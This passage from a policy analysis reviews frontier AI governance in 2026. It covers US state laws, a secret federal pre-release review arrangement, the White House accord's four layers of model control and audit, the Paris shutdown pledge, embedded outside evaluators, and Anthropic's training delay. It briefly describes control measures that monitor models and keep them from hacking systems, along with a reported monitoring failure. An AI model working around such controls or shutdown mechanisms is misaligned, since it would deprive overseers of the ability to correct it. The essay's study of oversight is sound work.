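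States considered stricter rules but rejected most of them. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS found no such "kill switch" requirement in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final RAISE Act omits it. Earlier drafts of SB 53 and RAISE also required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement, and only Illinois has made it mandatory. In CSIS's view, the bills that became law were the modest ones that resembled what companies already did.

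A reasonable argument for leaving the threshold open is that nobody has found a reliable way to tell when a model is too dangerous. Anthropic's biological tests remained ambiguous even after a long laboratory trial, and a legislature that had written a threshold into law in 2023 would probably have chosen the wrong one. But this argument better supports letting a regulator update the threshold than leaving the choice to the company that wants to release the model.

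The EU code partly closes the gap. Each signatory defines in advance which risks it will accept, and agrees to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks meet those criteria. The company still writes the criteria, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but a regulator oversees the code and can question the criteria and, under the AI Act, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

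These laws could also change, since opponents are still trying to override the state laws. Developers can weaken their frameworks without breaking any of these laws. SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes, but after it took effect, companies continued to omit such changes when describing their revisions.

### Access before release, and a rulebook nobody can read

Mythos, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, led the Trump administration to consider checking models before release. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a process in which developers would release such models "after they've been proven safe". This demanding standard would have required developers to withhold any such model that had not been proven safe.

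Trump's order of 2 June did much less. It lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a clause in the order under which nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order therefore contains no condition for stopping a release, and officials can't use it to create one.

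Ten days later the administration stopped a release anyway by applying export controls to Anthropic's models. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved the wider launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the government now in effect licenses frontier models. It also infers that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, which is plausible but unproven.

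In early August the administration briefed leading companies on the detailed arrangement that the June order called for, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports some of the terms, based on sources and press reports. The arrangement covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, though neither term is clearly defined. Companies can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and their own employees may have only limited access to it during that time.

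If that last detail is right, the arrangement addresses a real danger, since one of the models in the Hugging Face breach was in use inside OpenAI before its release. But a company can avoid the restriction by not submitting the model. The reported terms also include no test result that would block the model's release after 30 days. The arrangement does not appear to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download.

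Critics with very different politics object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes such rules, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The secrecy also matters for the norm, because without a published rule, outsiders can't tell whether the government was right to delay GPT-5.6 or whether the next model deserves the same treatment.

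### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September, is mostly about checking. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control and audit that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
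2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This could be an important improvement. An independent auditor might have noticed several control failures in 2026, such as the missing monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. Meta, Google and xAI, which had shown less interest in outside scrutiny than Anthropic, also signed.

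None of the accord's reported terms states when a company must stop training or selling a model. The duty to fix problems comes closest, but a company could continue while it worked on them. The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies will reduce the risks.

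The accord had no dates at first, but in December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

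Even so, the accord's dates make it easier to judge than many safety frameworks, since anyone can ask six companies in January who their auditor is.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, apparently the document that news outlets called the Paris Call. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists the UK, France, Japan, Canada, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the signatories. Mistral also signed, although it has never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list.

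The signatories agreed to work towards common evaluation methods, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and share information about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion.

Developers also promised to build reliable ways to shut down the models they control, including models still in training or used only by their own staff. This pledge comes closer than any of the other new ones to the duty to hold back. In one respect it is more practical than the Seoul text, because a company can't keep a promise to stop if it has no means of stopping. But the declaration sets no conditions under which a company must shut a model down, so a developer could keep its promise without ever using the mechanism.

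| New pledge in 2026 | Main content | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release | None |
| August arrangement | Unpublished terms for that access | None reported |
| White House accord | Four layers of control and audit | None reported |
| Paris declaration | Shared evaluation methods, incident reports, means of shutdown | None, though companies must be able to stop |

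In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which emerged from a meeting with King Charles III. They agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. LaCasse writes that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Amodei reports that they have begun work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR had received this access and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

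OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Such access addresses one of the worst weaknesses in the earlier arrangements. When OpenAI decided that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, outsiders had to base their arguments on OpenAI's own system card. An assessor inside the company could examine the tests, question staff who disagreed, and find out whether the company had changed its criteria late in the process.

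The comparison with bank examiners slightly overstates METR's power. An examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR is a nonprofit with no authority over anyone. It has access because the company invited it in, and it can embarrass the company by publishing. The relationship can also become tense, as in OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed, which partly concerned contact with METR. Still, few industries have given outside critics this much access without a law requiring it.

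### A delay of six weeks and an effect of three days

Anthropic's delay in training its next model is the best recent example of a company holding back. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation in full. Anthropic decided that it needed better alignment and security for its next generation of models, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

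The decision closely resembles what Anthropic's old pause commitment would have required, since that commitment also made training wait for security. The company made the decision voluntarily nine months after removing that requirement, and its competitors had promised nothing in return. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

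The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the six-week training delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because the delay affects only one training run, while the rest of Anthropic's research continues. If researchers use the extra time to improve their methods, the run will start later but produce a better model, which will recover much of the lost time.

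Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay could hurt Anthropic competitively and still make little difference to the world. Accepting such a delay is good evidence that a company takes the norm seriously, but it does little to show that the norm is keeping anyone safe.

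Anthropic is also experimenting with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to make its successors more capable, a measure that might do more if it lasts. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this up as AI took over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland supports such waiting periods but would make them longer, and would prefer to pause AI research altogether while the United States negotiates with China.

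Amodei rejects a general pause but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders cannot tell when this condition is met, because it depends entirely on what the company believes.

### The norm before and after

The White House obtained voluntary pledges from seven companies in July 2023 and eight more that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as steps to take while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action". Regulation came instead from state legislatures and the European Union, and it has helped some of the norm's three parts more than others.

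| Part of the norm | Seoul summit to early 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Companies chose their own thresholds and mostly tested their own models | California and the EU require companies to describe or carry out risk assessments; outsiders work inside two leading developers; six companies have promised to hire auditors |
| Disclose | Companies promised to publish frameworks, and eight of twenty did not | Large developers must publish frameworks in California and report serious incidents there and in the EU; the federal review rules are secret |
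| Hold back | Twenty companies promised to stop if they could not keep a risk below their threshold | The EU code has a similar condition; no American law or new pledge does; several companies have softened their own promises; some have delayed models |

Assessment has gained the most. Disclosure has gained legal force, but its quality is uneven. Meta and OpenAI have fallen far in Stanford's openness rankings.

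Restraint is harder to sum up because companies' pledges have weakened even though they have held back more in practice. In 2024 Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said leading companies had committed "to not develop or deploy AI models" whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. The White House accord contains no such commitment. Yet few companies had needed to hold anything back in 2024, whereas in 2026 OpenAI interrupted work on Astra and Anthropic postponed a training run.

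### Is auditing replacing restraint?

Norm replacement would mean that a different standard was taking the place of a declining duty to hold back. The new standard might be that a responsible developer submits to audits and reports incidents, and may then build what it likes. A fair amount of evidence supports this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all loosened their promises to stop, then signed pledges in 2026 with many provisions on auditors and evaluators but no limit on risk. Legislators in California and New York similarly kept the duty to publish but dropped shutdown requirements and deployment bans.

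The two standards can also conflict in practice. An auditor under the White House accord will check whether a company's controls work. But a developer with working controls can still have a model that nobody should release, just as a company with accurate books can be nearly bankrupt. If the public took a clean audit as proof of safety, the developer would find it easier to release the model.

But some facts count against the view that assessment and disclosure have replaced restraint as the standard. Both were part of the norm from the beginning, and many of the people who want more auditing also want more restraint. Amodei, who brought evaluators into Anthropic, proposes letting the government block releases, and even internal training, when the risk is unacceptable. The FRONTIER Act combines audits with emergency orders to stop. If companies had come to regard audits as a substitute for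 restraint, Anthropic would have had little reason to delay its next model a month after METR's staff moved in.

Companies seem to be moving from following rules set in advance to deciding case by case when to hold back. Under the early frameworks, a company stated beforehand what would make it stop. In 2026 Anthropic's leaders decided to wait, and government officials decided that GPT-5.6 should be delayed, but no published condition required either decision. Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI's framework did contain a threshold. Case-by-case decisions can be wise, and they can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw. But a company that decides not to wait has broken no promise, so critics have no violation to condemn.

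Companies' responses to the auditors' first findings will be better evidence than any available now of whether auditing supports restraint or replaces it. If an auditor reports in 2027 that a company's controls don't work, and the company stops the affected training run until they do, auditing will have supported restraint. If the company promises improvements but continues the run, the view that auditing is replacing restraint will look much stronger.

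### Is law giving weak promises real force?

On the rival reading, the important change is that a few duties have become binding, even if the frameworks now promise less. In 2024, no court or regulator could penalise a company for ignoring its own framework merely because the company had promised to follow it.

OpenAI's behaviour gives this some support. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had to defend its conduct as both lawful and responsible, and it later explained in writing how it complies. A company that expects to explain itself to an attorney general will probably keep better records of its close calls. The EU code goes further, because companies are supposed to stop when a risk is unacceptable and the system carries large penalties.

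No authority is publicly known to have fined a developer for breaking its safety framework, and New York's law has yet to take effect. The American laws also make enforceable only what a company has chosen to write in its framework. If legal risk leads companies to write less, their commitments could weaken even as enforcement improves. Anthropic and Meta both weakened their frameworks within four months of SB 53 taking effect, although Anthropic gave reasons other than legal risk, and earlier revisions had weakened frameworks just as much.

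Legislators could reduce that incentive by setting a minimum standard for frameworks, or by requiring a regulator's approval before a company lowers a threshold. SB 53 does neither. The EU code comes closer because the AI Office can challenge what a company calls acceptable. But the Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, and nobody yet knows how it will respond when a company calls a serious risk acceptable.
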